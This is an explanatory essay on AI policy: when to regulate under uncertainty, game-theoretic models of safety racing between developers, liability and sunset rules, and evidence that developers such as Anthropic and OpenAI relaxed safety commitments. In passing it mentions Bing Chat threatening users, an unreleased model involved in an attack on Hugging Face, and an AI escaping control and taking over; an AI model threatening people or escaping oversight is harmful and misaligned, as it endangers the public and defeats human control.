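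People who want to freeze AI regulation because nobody yet knows which rules are good are also making a commitment before the evidence is conclusive. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed stopping states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. Winter and Bullock objected that Congress would probably have neither reversed the freeze nor passed federal rules in its place.

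Whether to act early therefore depends on which mistake is easier to correct, acting unnecessarily or waiting too long. A two-month hold on an open-weight release is much easier to reverse than the release itself. Regulations also differ in this respect, since a duty to report accidents is easier to reverse than a permanent licensing agency.

### When waiting is informative

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) analyzes how fast society should adopt a technology when people learn about its dangers simply as time passes. In the model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology is harmful, a disaster reveals this at some unknown date. From then on it does more harm than good wherever people use it, and some sectors can't switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable tool does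 more harm when people misuse it, so they make the damage proportional to the technology's productivity.

Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In the economists' numerical example, society initially estimates a 20% chance that the technology is harmful. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimate falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

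A sector should switch when the extra output from the new technology exceeds

(chance that it is harmful) × (yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive) × (chance of being trapped) × (loss if trapped).

In the example, the first three numbers start at 20%, 5% and 50%, which multiply to 0.5% a year. No sector should switch immediately, because the loss if trapped is so large and the new technology's initial advantage is so small. As the danger looks less likely and the new technology's advantage grows, the sectors where it could do the least damage should switch first and the most dangerous ones last. Private companies would switch too soon, because they bear only part of the damage.

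Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should often take longer to adopt a technology that improves faster. One reason is that the damage in trapped sectors also grows faster, and the other is that a short delay matters little when the technology promises large benefits far into the future. The economists discount the future at 4% a year. If the damage is three times output and the technology improves by 2.6% a year, a trapped sector loses about 143 years' worth of its current output, after subtracting what the technology produces. If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, the loss is 1,000 years' worth.

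These losses are so large because Acemoglu and Lensman's example assumes that the trapped sectors never escape. With growth of 3.8% and a discount rate of 4%, damage a century after the disaster counts for 82% as much as damage on the first day. Changing the assumption that the sectors stay trapped forever reverses the example's result.

| | Technology improves by 2.6% a year | Technology improves by 3.8% a year |
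|---|---|---|
| Trapped sectors never escape | Adoption starts in year 18 and finishes in year 43 | Adoption starts in year 9 and finishes in year 59 |
| Trapped sectors escape after ten years | Adoption starts in year 6 and finishes in year 18 | Adoption starts in year 2 and finishes in year 10 |

The argument for slowing down because AI is improving quickly therefore holds only if the harm grows with capability and lasts for a very long time, as a permanent loss of control would. Acemoglu and Lensman's own example is chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even if they harmed students' learning. Schools could be stuck with them for several years, but hardly for a century. The economists also leave out ways to make the technology safer, and they acknowledge that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse.

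### When only use is informative

Acemoglu and Lensman say their assumption about learning is mostly a simplification. Gans assumes that only use reveals harm, and adds that wider use makes the harm more likely to appear.

A cautious regulator may then want a limited release as an experiment. Take the earlier illustration, with a benefit of 1 in each period and possible damage of 4, and suppose nobody can withdraw the technology. If the chance of harm is 20%, the best policy is to let about 69% of people use it in the first period. At 25% the expected benefit of use is zero, but it is still worth letting half of them use it, purely for the information. Above about 28% nobody should. (These figures come from solving Gans's equation directly. The formula for partial adoption in his 2024 draft gives different ones, and it is inconsistent with his own cut-off for full adoption.)

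Which assumption is right depends on the harm. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work for products such as drugs, which behave much the same inside and outside the laboratory. He expects them to work less well when people change their behaviour in response to a technology, as they might with a new social media algorithm. Researchers can study, without releasing anything, whether a model can help a novice make a virus, as they did in the 2025 trial with Active Site. Delaying a model's release can therefore be informative when the worry is its biological abilities, but is much less likely to reveal how the model will affect teaching or politics.

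In both models, a period without harm is also grounds for optimism, and people can easily read too much into it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, note that the space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it was destroyed on its tenth. A spacecraft with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on every flight would still complete nine in a row about 39% of the time. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) finds that such growing optimism is the worst case for a regulator when harms are rare and extreme, and that a firm upper limit on use protects against it.

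### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning from both the passage of time and the technology's use. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. The company may know more about the danger than the regulator does, and the regulator doesn't know how much more. The paper recommends an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator adjusts as it learns more. For example, a regulator might allow a new model one million users for three months, then ten million if no serious misuse had come to light. The company could always scale up more slowly without a penalty.

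Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof begins with a company that knows nothing the regulator doesn't. In that case, no rule can do better than the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself, so the regulator sets the cap along that path. If the company knows more, it can use its knowledge only to stay below the cap. They assume that the company is more eager to expand than society would want, because it captures an outsized share of the gains or bears only part of the harm. If even such a company holds back, society is better off. The company's private knowledge therefore can't make the outcome worse than the one the regulator planned for, and no other rule guarantees more.

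Using maximin this way is more sensible than applying it to AI as a whole. The regulator prepares for the worst case only in what the company knows and wants, and still uses ordinary probabilities to estimate whether the technology is dangerous.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the number of possible scales is finite, then among rules with this guarantee, only the adaptive cap would never give the regulator a reason to replace it later. This is valuable because a company that expects the regulator to back down may ignore a rule or lobby against it instead of preparing to comply.

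The guarantee fails if companies are too cautious. A cap can't make a developer serve hospitals if it avoids them for fear of lawsuits. The model also includes only one company and no foreign rivals, and assumes the regulator can measure the technology's scale. A cap on the number of customers would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since the unreleased AI model involved had no customers. For frontier developers, the measure of scale would have to include their internal use of AI models.

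### How much evidence to demand

All these models assume that evidence reaches the regulator. But companies hold much of it, and the law determines whether they have to share it. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) want policy both to follow scientific evidence and to help produce it. They suggest that when experts disagree about a risk, policymakers should look for ways to get evidence faster. In an earlier article, many of the same scholars wrote that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments make heavy policy commitments.

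Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent that evidence from being produced. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also have a legal reason not to investigate too closely, because a plaintiff's lawyers can use an engineer's written warning against them in court. Casper and colleagues quote published legal advice that cautions companies about this risk. If Congress waits for developers to document a danger, it may not get that evidence, because their lawyers may have told them not to put it in writing.

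Casper and colleagues also compare recent calls for evidence with the tobacco industry's methods. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen scholars who wrote the earlier article had business interests that it didn't disclose. (A later note acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them.) Those interests are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't refute it. The historical comparison is weaker than it looks because it includes only dangers that proved real: tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. It leaves out false alarms, in which the people who asked for more evidence would look wise.

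Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by barring the release of a certain model. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. But ignorance is a reason to adopt a process rule, since the rule would reduce it. They list fifteen measures that would produce evidence. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States only one, a government AI institute. California and New York have since required developers to publish some of the missing information.

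The two sides largely agree on process rules. The California report also supports public disclosure, outside testing, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues accept simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as past harm. They observe that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause terrible harm.

People disagree about how much evidence a government should have before it imposes a substantive rule. No single standard can be right for all such rules, because they differ so much in cost and in how easily a government can withdraw them. Strong hints of danger from laboratory tests could justify delaying the release of one open-weight model by two months, but a permanent ban on a whole class of models would need far better evidence.

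Process rules can delay products, just as substantive rules do. Casper and colleagues call the burden of registering a model "practically negligible", which is probably true. But if the law required an outside risk assessment before every release and only a few organisations were qualified to do it, developers would have to wait for an assessor.

### Building capacity now and regulating later

Winter and Bullock turn this preference for gathering evidence into a general strategy, which they call radical optionality. (Bullock is the LawAI researcher who doubted Amodei's November essay.) They want governments to avoid heavy rules for now and to prepare to write good ones later. The strategy starts from four assumptions:

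1. AI may bring changes as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
2. Nobody knows which abilities, benefits and dangers it will bring.
3. A technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

The preparations include reporting duties, audits, whistleblower protection, better security for model parameters and the hiring of many more technical experts. Winter and Bullock say these would barely slow innovation. The Biden administration's proposed reporting rule, for instance, would in effect have required about five companies to email the government every few months. Taxpayers would pay for most of the strategy. Britain already gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times as much money as the United States gives its counterpart.

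They go too far when they recommend spending "an almost unlimited amount of money" on the grounds that even a 5% chance of success would justify it. The justification depends on how much good success would do. A $1 billion programme with a 5% chance of working is justified only if success would be worth at least $20 billion. In the example of a catastrophe that kills 1.3 million Americans, success would have to cut the probability by about 0.15 percentage points. An excellent testing institute might achieve that, but a badly run one would not, however much money it had.

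Some critics fear that a regulator with more power will find reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock answer that elected officials should supervise the regulator closely, and they deliberately leave wider emergency powers out of their plan. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 supports them on one point, because it shows that a government can take drastic action without a specialised regulator. The order targeted foreigners, but it led Anthropic to switch the models off for Americans as well. Officials with more expertise and more precise powers might have found a narrower solution.

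A more serious objection is that regulatory capacity may come too late. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. The open-weight release of a very dangerous model would be one example. Winter and Bullock's own assumptions strengthen this objection. If a competent regulator takes four years to build and the dangerous abilities arrive in two, a government that waits for its regulator to be ready before imposing heavy rules will act too late. They published their essay in April 2026, and by September OpenAI had classified a model as "Critical" for cyber risk.

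They also do not say what evidence would show that the time for heavy rules has come. Without an agreed sign, opponents of regulation can always say that it is too early. Even with one, Congress might need a year or more to pass a law, which could be too late.

As a partial remedy, Winter and Bullock mention rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. Congress could decide now, for example, that developers must stop releasing open-weight models above a certain capability if a controlled trial shows that such models at least double novices' success in making a virus. The rule would cost developers almost nothing until the trial produced that result, and would then apply without another vote. An independent body would have to run the trial, because developers could otherwise avoid the rule by never doing the research. Legislators might also choose the wrong trigger, but a rule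 that hasn't taken effect is easier to correct than one that companies have spent years obeying.

### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Legislators can also pass a rule now and make it easier to remove later. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends that rules for new technologies normally change with the evidence and be reviewed at regular intervals. A scheduled review requires officials to examine whether a rule is working, but the rule stays in force unless they act on the findings. A sunset clause ends the rule on a set date unless legislators vote to renew it.

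An expiry date is therefore the stronger protection against keeping a bad law through inertia. Suppose Congress required a 60-day wait before the release of every frontier model, and the law expired after three years. To renew it, supporters would have to show that testers had found dangers during the waits that justified the delay. The expiry date should fall after useful evidence is expected, such as the results of a new laboratory trial. The law should also require developers and testers to record what they learned during each wait, so that the review can use new data rather than repeat the original argument.

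Neither device can reverse the losses a rule causes while it is in force. A country that has lost six months of its lead over a rival doesn't get them back when the law expires. Each renewal also gives lobbyists a chance to weaken the rule. Experts may hesitate to join a regulator that could close in three years, so it is better to put an expiry date on a particular restriction than on the agency that enforces it.

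Developers may also plan around an expiry date. If a waiting rule is due to end in March, a company with a model ready in February has a reason to hold it back for a few weeks to escape the rule. That does little harm if the company can later withdraw the model. But if a ban on releasing dangerous open-weight models lapsed for even a week because Congress was deadlocked, a developer could publish one that week, and Congress could not recall it afterward. Such a ban should stay in force until the regulator finds it is no longer needed, with scheduled reviews to make sure someone checks.

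## How competition can push developers to cut safety

Suppose a developer could spend $10 million on a precaution that would prevent $1 billion of expected damage to other people. If it doesn't have to pay for that damage, it saves money by skipping the precaution. This is an ordinary externality, a harm that falls on people other than the company causing it. Competition doesn't cause this problem, because a developer with no rivals would skip the precaution too.

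In a race to the bottom, each company cuts safety because its rivals may, even though all of them would prefer that none did. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how this might happen. One company shortens its safety tests to release sooner, and the others do the same to protect their market positions. They end up in roughly the same positions as before, with less safety than any of them wanted.

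The public has a reason to restrain companies whose actions create an externality. If those companies are also in a race to the bottom, they have a reason to want restraint too, as long as it applies to all of them.

### A game with two companies

In a simple example, two companies race to build a profitable model. The winner gets a prize of 100 unless there is a catastrophe, which destroys the prize and costs each company 200. The chance of catastrophe is 2% if both companies are careful, 6% if one rushes and 10% if both rush. A company that rushes against a careful rival wins three times out of four. If both rush or both are careful, each has an even chance of winning.

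If both companies are careful, each can expect a payoff of 98% × 50 − 2% × 200 = 45. The same calculation gives the other payoffs.

| | The rival is careful | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| The company is careful | 45 | 11.5 |
| The company rushes | 58.5 | 25 |

Rushing earns a company 13.5 more whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush and get 25 each, although each would have got 45 if neither had rushed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

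When one company starts to rush, it takes an expected 23.5 of the prize from its careful rival, but the added danger leaves each of them 10 worse off. The company that rushes therefore gains 13.5 overall, and its rival loses 33.5. Rushing is worthwhile because the companies are competing for the prize. If they had agreed to split it equally whoever won, the company that rushed would have lost 10.

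A penalty of more than 13.5 removes the incentive to rush. If it works, neither company pays it and each is 20 better off than in the race, so both would have reason to support it. But 13.5 is enough only if the penalty is nearly certain. If the regulator catches only one rusher in four, the penalty has to exceed 54. It also has to grow with the prize. If 100 stands for $100 billion, the penalty must exceed $13.5 billion, whereas California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. A fine that small can't outweigh the gain from winning such a race, although the power to block a release might.

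Even if the companies stopped racing, the public would still bear part of the risk. Suppose a catastrophe would also cost the public 10,000. If both companies are careful, the remaining 2% risk costs the public 200 on average, more than twice the 90 that the companies expect to earn between them. Unless customers gained a great deal from the model, the public would want more caution than the companies would choose together.

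### When trust would be enough

In the worked game, each company's rushing adds the same amount of danger. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay about whether rivals should build superintelligence at all, assumes instead that only the winner's system matters. Under that assumption, if one side is already building, a second builder affects who wins but not the chance of disaster.

In the essay's model, a side gains by building alone only if the chance of disaster is below

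value of winning / (value of winning + loss from disaster).

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit is 10%. Above that, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, but still prefers to build if the other is building. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit.

A small change to the risk turns the two-company game into a stag hunt. If the risk is 12% whether one company rushes or both do, a company that rushes against a careful rival gets 42, less than the 45 it would get by staying careful. But if the rival rushes, the company gets 20 by rushing too and loses 2 by staying careful. Each company would choose to be careful if it could be sure the other would be, so they might need an inspector to confirm that both are careful more than a fine to deter rushing.

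Which game fits better probably depends on the risk. Misuse resembles the original game because the risk grows with each company that releases a poorly protected model. A system escaping control and taking over looks more like the stag hunt, because a single reckless company might be enough to cause it. The same developers could face both risks at once.

### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. At a level of 0.7, the winner's AI has a 70% chance of succeeding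 and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the winning team and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity". At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The researchers look for the equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

For example, if five teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each has a one-in-five chance of winning. Cutting safety by one percentage point makes disaster one point more likely if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by a fifth of a point. The cut also raises its chance of winning by half a point, and the expected value of a win equals the team's safety level. Teams therefore keep cutting until the gain per point,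 half the safety level, equals the loss per point, a fifth. This leaves safety at 40% and the chance of disaster at 60%. With only two teams, each is more likely to win and so to suffer from its own carelessness, and both choose complete safety.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for the same example:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
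| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous because a leader who sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. A leader whose capability is only 0.3 above the second team's chooses a safety level of 0.3, which carries a 70% risk of disaster. If the gap is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe without falling behind.

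Both results have exceptions. Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak. Knowing everyone's capability, rather than only their own, also leads teams to take fewer risks when enmity is low and capability matters little.

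An enmity of 1 is extreme for companies, because it would mean that OpenAI's managers saw a safe success by Anthropic as no better than a disaster. Halving the enmity lowers the risk for five ignorant teams from 60% to 20%, so the percentages are much less reliable than the direction of the effects.

The result about information, which is sometimes used to argue for secrecy, concerns what teams know about each other's capabilities, not their precautions. Frontier developers already learn a lot about their rivals' capabilities by using their products. Publishing a safety policy would reveal little more about those capabilities, and in a stag hunt it could give rivals the assurance they need to be cautious too.

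### Racing for a prize not worth winning

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people at a wide range of mental tasks. The companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, whereas the teams in the 2013 model choose only how much safety to give up. Speed makes a company more likely to build AGI first, and safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the company down.

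If the same total resources are split among more companies, each company spends a larger fraction of its share on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Beyond a certain number of companies, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative even for the companies themselves, but they keep racing. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate".

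In the two-company game, this can happen if each company's loss from a catastrophe rises from 200 to 500. When both rush, each can expect to lose 5, so both would rather that nobody had started. But a company that became careful while its rival rushed would expect to lose 6.5. If it left the race and its departure halved the risk to 5%, it would still lose 25 on average, with no chance of the prize.

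This could explain why executives warn that AI might kill everyone while spending billions to build it. They may believe the warning and still think that quitting would leave them worse off. It could also explain why companies ask for regulation. The Cato Institute suggests that they want rules to keep out competitors. Bueno de Mesquita gave UChicago Harris a less cynical reason, that companies may support common rules because such rules ease the pressure to sacrifice safety. Both motives lead to the same public statements, so the statements alone can't show which one a company has.

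In this model, restricting computing power and other resources can lower or raise the risk of catastrophe, depending on how many companies are competing. In a crowded market, giving each company more resources makes catastrophe more likely, so restricting them should reduce the risk. When there are few companies, extra resources make catastrophe less likely, because companies can use them to improve safety as well as speed. To use this result, a regulator would need to know the number of companies at which the effect reverses, which nobody has measured for the real industry.

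### Releasing too early or waiting too long

Competition can also make companies too slow. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two companies, each with a new model that may be unsafe. A company can release its model immediately and learn from what happens, or test it privately before releasing it. If one company releases first and its model proves safe, it has a first-mover advantage and keeps more than half of the market after its rival arrives.

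The table puts illustrative numbers into their equations. One unit is what a company would earn in one period if it had a safe model and the whole market. A company with the whole market loses 10 units if it causes a catastrophe, and two companies that release together share this loss. The two companies' models are so similar that either both are safe or both are dangerous.

| Situation | Both release now | Both wait | One releases alone | One waits while its rival releases | Likely outcome |
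|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of danger, perfect tests, first mover keeps 70% of the market | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.27 | Both release now |
| Same, but first mover keeps 60% | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.36 | Both release or both wait |
| 13% chance of danger, tests catch three-quarters of dangers, first mover keeps 55% | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.39 | Both wait |

When the first mover keeps 70%, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma and release models untested, even though both would prefer to test them. At 60%, they are in a stag hunt, where a company releases early only because it fears that its rival will. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out.

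In the last case, the companies would earn more if both released now, but each waits for the other to take the risk. One release would reveal whether both models are safe, and the company that waited could then enter the market without danger. But if a catastrophe would do enough damage to other people, society is better off when both companies wait and test, even though they do so for selfish reasons.

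When rival models are more similar, companies have stronger reasons both to wait and to rush. A company can learn more about its own model's safety from a rival's release, so it gains more by waiting. But if its own model is safe, its rival's probably is too, so the company can expect competition later and has more reason to secure customers first. Frontier developers use broadly similar methods, so a law that assumes they always rush might misjudge some of them.

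The model assumes that a company can withdraw a dangerous product and stop the harm, which isn't true of an open-weight release.

### How to slow everyone down

All the models support the case for rules that apply to every competitor, because a common rule lets companies be careful without losing the prize to a rival. The size of the benefit is less certain. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) imagines three developers during a period when AI increasingly takes over AI research. If they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common limit on research, chosen only to serve the developers' joint interests, extends the period to 69 months and lowers the risk to 4.1%.

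Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates, and takes the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project. He also finds that the contest explains most of the race, but this follows largely from how he set up the model. He first assumed how fast the developers race. Their impatience and their neglect of harm to one another accounted for less than a tenth of the incentive needed to reach that speed, so he set the strength of the contest to supply the rest.

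In Gan's racing scenario, developers spend 5% of their computing power on safety. A law requiring all of them to spend 25% would cut the risk only from 75% to 53.6%, because they would still gain as much from speeding up. Gan therefore expects the September accord between the White House and six technology companies, which sets no limit on speed, to do little about the race. Outside this scenario, safety work might be much more effective than Gan assumes, and the accord's audits could also give companies in a stag hunt the assurance they need.

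A rule for all developers has to target the right behaviour. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, argues that a minimum quality standard can produce the best release date, while a mandatory wait makes models worse. Suppose two companies would each release a model in month 12. Under a mandatory three-month wait, Qi expects them to submit their models in month 9 and still release them in month 12. Because the companies can't change a model during the wait, customers get a model that has had three months less development.

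That conclusion doesn't appear to follow from Qi's assumptions. An equal wait for everyone reduces the value of every submission date by the same proportion, so it gives companies no reason to submit earlier. They should still submit in month 12 and release the same models in month 15. The warning about frozen models is still useful, because a wait loses much of its value if developers can't fix the faults that testers find.

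Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes. Choi and colleagues calculate that a company should pay for less than the full damage, because it also doesn't receive the full benefit of a safe model. If customers gain as much from a safe model as the company earns, the right liability is half the damage. Setting liability this way corrects the externality, but companies may still race for the first-mover advantage.

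Liability could also stop the race if it fell only on companies that rushed. In the original two-company game, a company that rushed would have to owe more than 225 after a catastrophe, on top of the 200 it would lose anyway. That is over twice the prize, and a bankrupt company might be unable to pay it. Compulsory insurance would help, since the insurer would have its own reason to check precautions. One comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, suggests that developers could jointly own an insurer and police each other through it. That might work for accidents the developers could afford to cover, but the worst catastrophes would bankrupt the insurer too.

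Reducing the number of competitors is a riskier remedy. If the two companies merged, they would be careful and expect 90 between them instead of 50. But the merged company would still ignore harm to the public, and could raise prices and lobby the government for weak rules. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider a cautious public project, which could encourage private companies to slow down without giving one of them a monopoly.

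Weakening the first-mover advantage would reduce the reward for rushing without removing competitors. In the two-company game, rushing is no longer worthwhile if it raises a company's chance of winning to only 60% instead of 75%. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models, which give customers alternatives to the leader's product. For the most dangerous models, this would reduce racing but create another risk, because nobody can reverse the release. Letting customers easily move their data and settings between AI assistants would be safer, and would mean that a developer lost fewer customers by arriving a few months later.

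### Does speed cost safety, and does being first pay?

The argument that competition reduces safety holds only if safety measures slow a company down, being first is profitable, and customers don't reward safety enough to make up for the delay.

Some safety measures don't slow a company down much, and some also improve the product. A company that wants to sell an AI agent to a bank needs the agent to follow instructions and stay out of files it has no permission to open. Better safeguards can also please customers, as when Anthropic made its filters block fewer legitimate cybersecurity requests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that competition doesn't always reduce safety, partly because reliable systems have benefits of their own. Competition mainly threatens measures that take time or reduce sales without improving the product, such as another month of testing for biological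 misuse.

Being first can benefit a developer in several ways. Users' questions and corrections help it improve its model, which attracts more users. Companies that build their work around one model find it costly to switch. A developer with the best model can also use it to write code and run experiments for the next one. Choi and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that the advantage from user data may be weak if rivals can get similar data or if extra data soon stops helping.

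Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that no lead so far has been decisive. But a close race can be more dangerous than a lopsided one because a small cut in safety can change who wins, as Armstrong and colleagues' model of such a race shows. Even if past leads were worth little, developers may race for a future one if they expect it to become permanent once AI can improve itself. That lead would come from using an AI model inside the company, so a rule that applied only to public releases would leave much of the incentive to race in place.

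Competition for customers protects customers much better than it protects everyone else. A hospital will pay more for a model that doesn't leak patients' records or invent drug doses. But it gains almost nothing from a filter that stops a stranger from making a virus, and it can't see whether the developer contains its unreleased models.

A developer might still fear the public's reaction to a disaster. Another comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* predicts that developers will want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 American reactor accident, because of the backlash from the public and regulators. That fear is a real incentive to be careful, but a backlash would hurt careful developers along with the careless one. Each company would bear only part of the damage it did to the industry's reputation, so it might hope that others would protect that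 reputation.

### People in a simulated race

The models assume that people calculate their interests well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how people behaved when they played such a game. Pairs of participants chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and every round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

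The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that a rival's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose the unsafe option in the next round. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks, but that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

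The response to a rival's choice fits the idea that companies copy each other's risks, but Fernández Domingos and Han looked for it only after their main predictions had failed. The experiment can't show that competition causes unsafe behaviour, because every participant faced the same kind of competition and nobody played alone. The setbacks also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. Unlike companies, the participants had no board, legal department or employees who might resign in protest.

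### A race to the top

Some developers, Anthropic among them, reply that competition can raise safety standards. They argue that a company that takes good precautions attracts customers and researchers, so its rivals have to adopt similar precautions to keep up. On this view, a careful company should compete at the frontier, because its rivals would have nothing to copy if it dropped out.

This can work if safety is visible and helps a company win. In the two-company game, suppose customers prefer careful companies, which cuts a rushing company's chance of winning from 75% to 50%. Rushing then leaves a company 10 worse off whatever its rival does, so both choose to be careful without any law. A leader can also publish its safety methods. If a new technique lets every developer find dangerous behaviour in a day instead of a month, rivals can adopt it without falling behind, and developers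 gain less by skipping the test.

A public promise to be careful could also influence rivals, but how much depends on the game. In the original two-company game, the rival rushes anyway and the company that kept its promise gets a payoff of 11.5. In a stag hunt, the promise could be enough on its own to make the rival careful, provided the rival believes it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals slow down in response to a credible commitment. In Gan's model they slow down only partly, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

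A company has little reason to respond to a rival's promise that it can't check. Qi also finds that voluntary commitments can last only if companies can see each other's commitments and detect violations. A company can't easily show its rivals how it tests an unreleased model without revealing secrets. An outside auditor with access to several companies could solve that problem, but a company could still rush if it refused to let the auditor in.

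The race to the top therefore works best for precautions that are cheap, visible or useful to customers, and worst for expensive precautions against harm to strangers, where the externality is largest. But a careful company can still encourage the expensive ones by showing that they are practical. If one developer completes a demanding test in two weeks, its rivals will find it harder to tell a legislature that such a test would take a year.

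## Whether developers have in fact lowered their safety standards

The race models predict that developers will lower their safety standards because their rivals might. The best evidence for this would be a developer that lowered an existing standard because of competition. A developer that never had the standard doesn't count, and neither does one that dropped a test because the test didn't work. The best evidence against the prediction would be a developer that held back an AI model to its own significant disadvantage when no accident had forced it to.

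Most of the evidence consists of policies and announcements, because outsiders rarely see how carefully a company tests. One exception is a Financial Times report from April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. People familiar with the tests said the testing had become less thorough, and blamed pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automation could explain much of the time saved, so the shorter schedule alone doesn't prove that standards fell. The complaints about thoroughness are better evidence, but they were anonymous and outsiders couldn't check them.

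### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any developer. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities trigger which protections. If the protections weren't ready, Anthropic's policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* reports that Anthropic now promises to delay a dangerous model only while it believes it has a "significant lead". According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's main reason is that the danger from AI depends on what every frontier developer does. Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, it would fall behind, less careful companies might take the lead,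 and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. This is the clearest case on record of a developer lowering a standard and giving competition as the reason.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons besides competition: unclear thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that no company could meet alone. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but those results don't show that the risk is high either. It also cited a RAND report that calls the strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". Slower competition would have given Anthropic more time to work on these problems but would not have solved them.

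Anthropic also kept the protections it already had, such as filters against chemical and biological misuse. The old promise was weaker than many people thought, because since October 2024 a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund, who already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, think it is better for the company to admit that it wouldn't than to keep a promise it wouldn't honour. They add that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding, and that some of those people now trust its other commitments less.

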